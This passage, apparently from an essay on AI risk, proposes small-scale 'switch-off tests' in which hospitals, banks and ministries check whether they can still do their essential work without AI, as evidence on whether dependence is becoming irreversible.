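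The switch-off test gives the most direct evidence on the fifth step, and hospitals, banks and ministries could run it on a small scale without waiting for a real failure. The claim that dependence is becoming irreversible would look much weaker if most of them could still do their essential work. If a growing number could not, the danger would be increasing even if superintelligence were still decades away.
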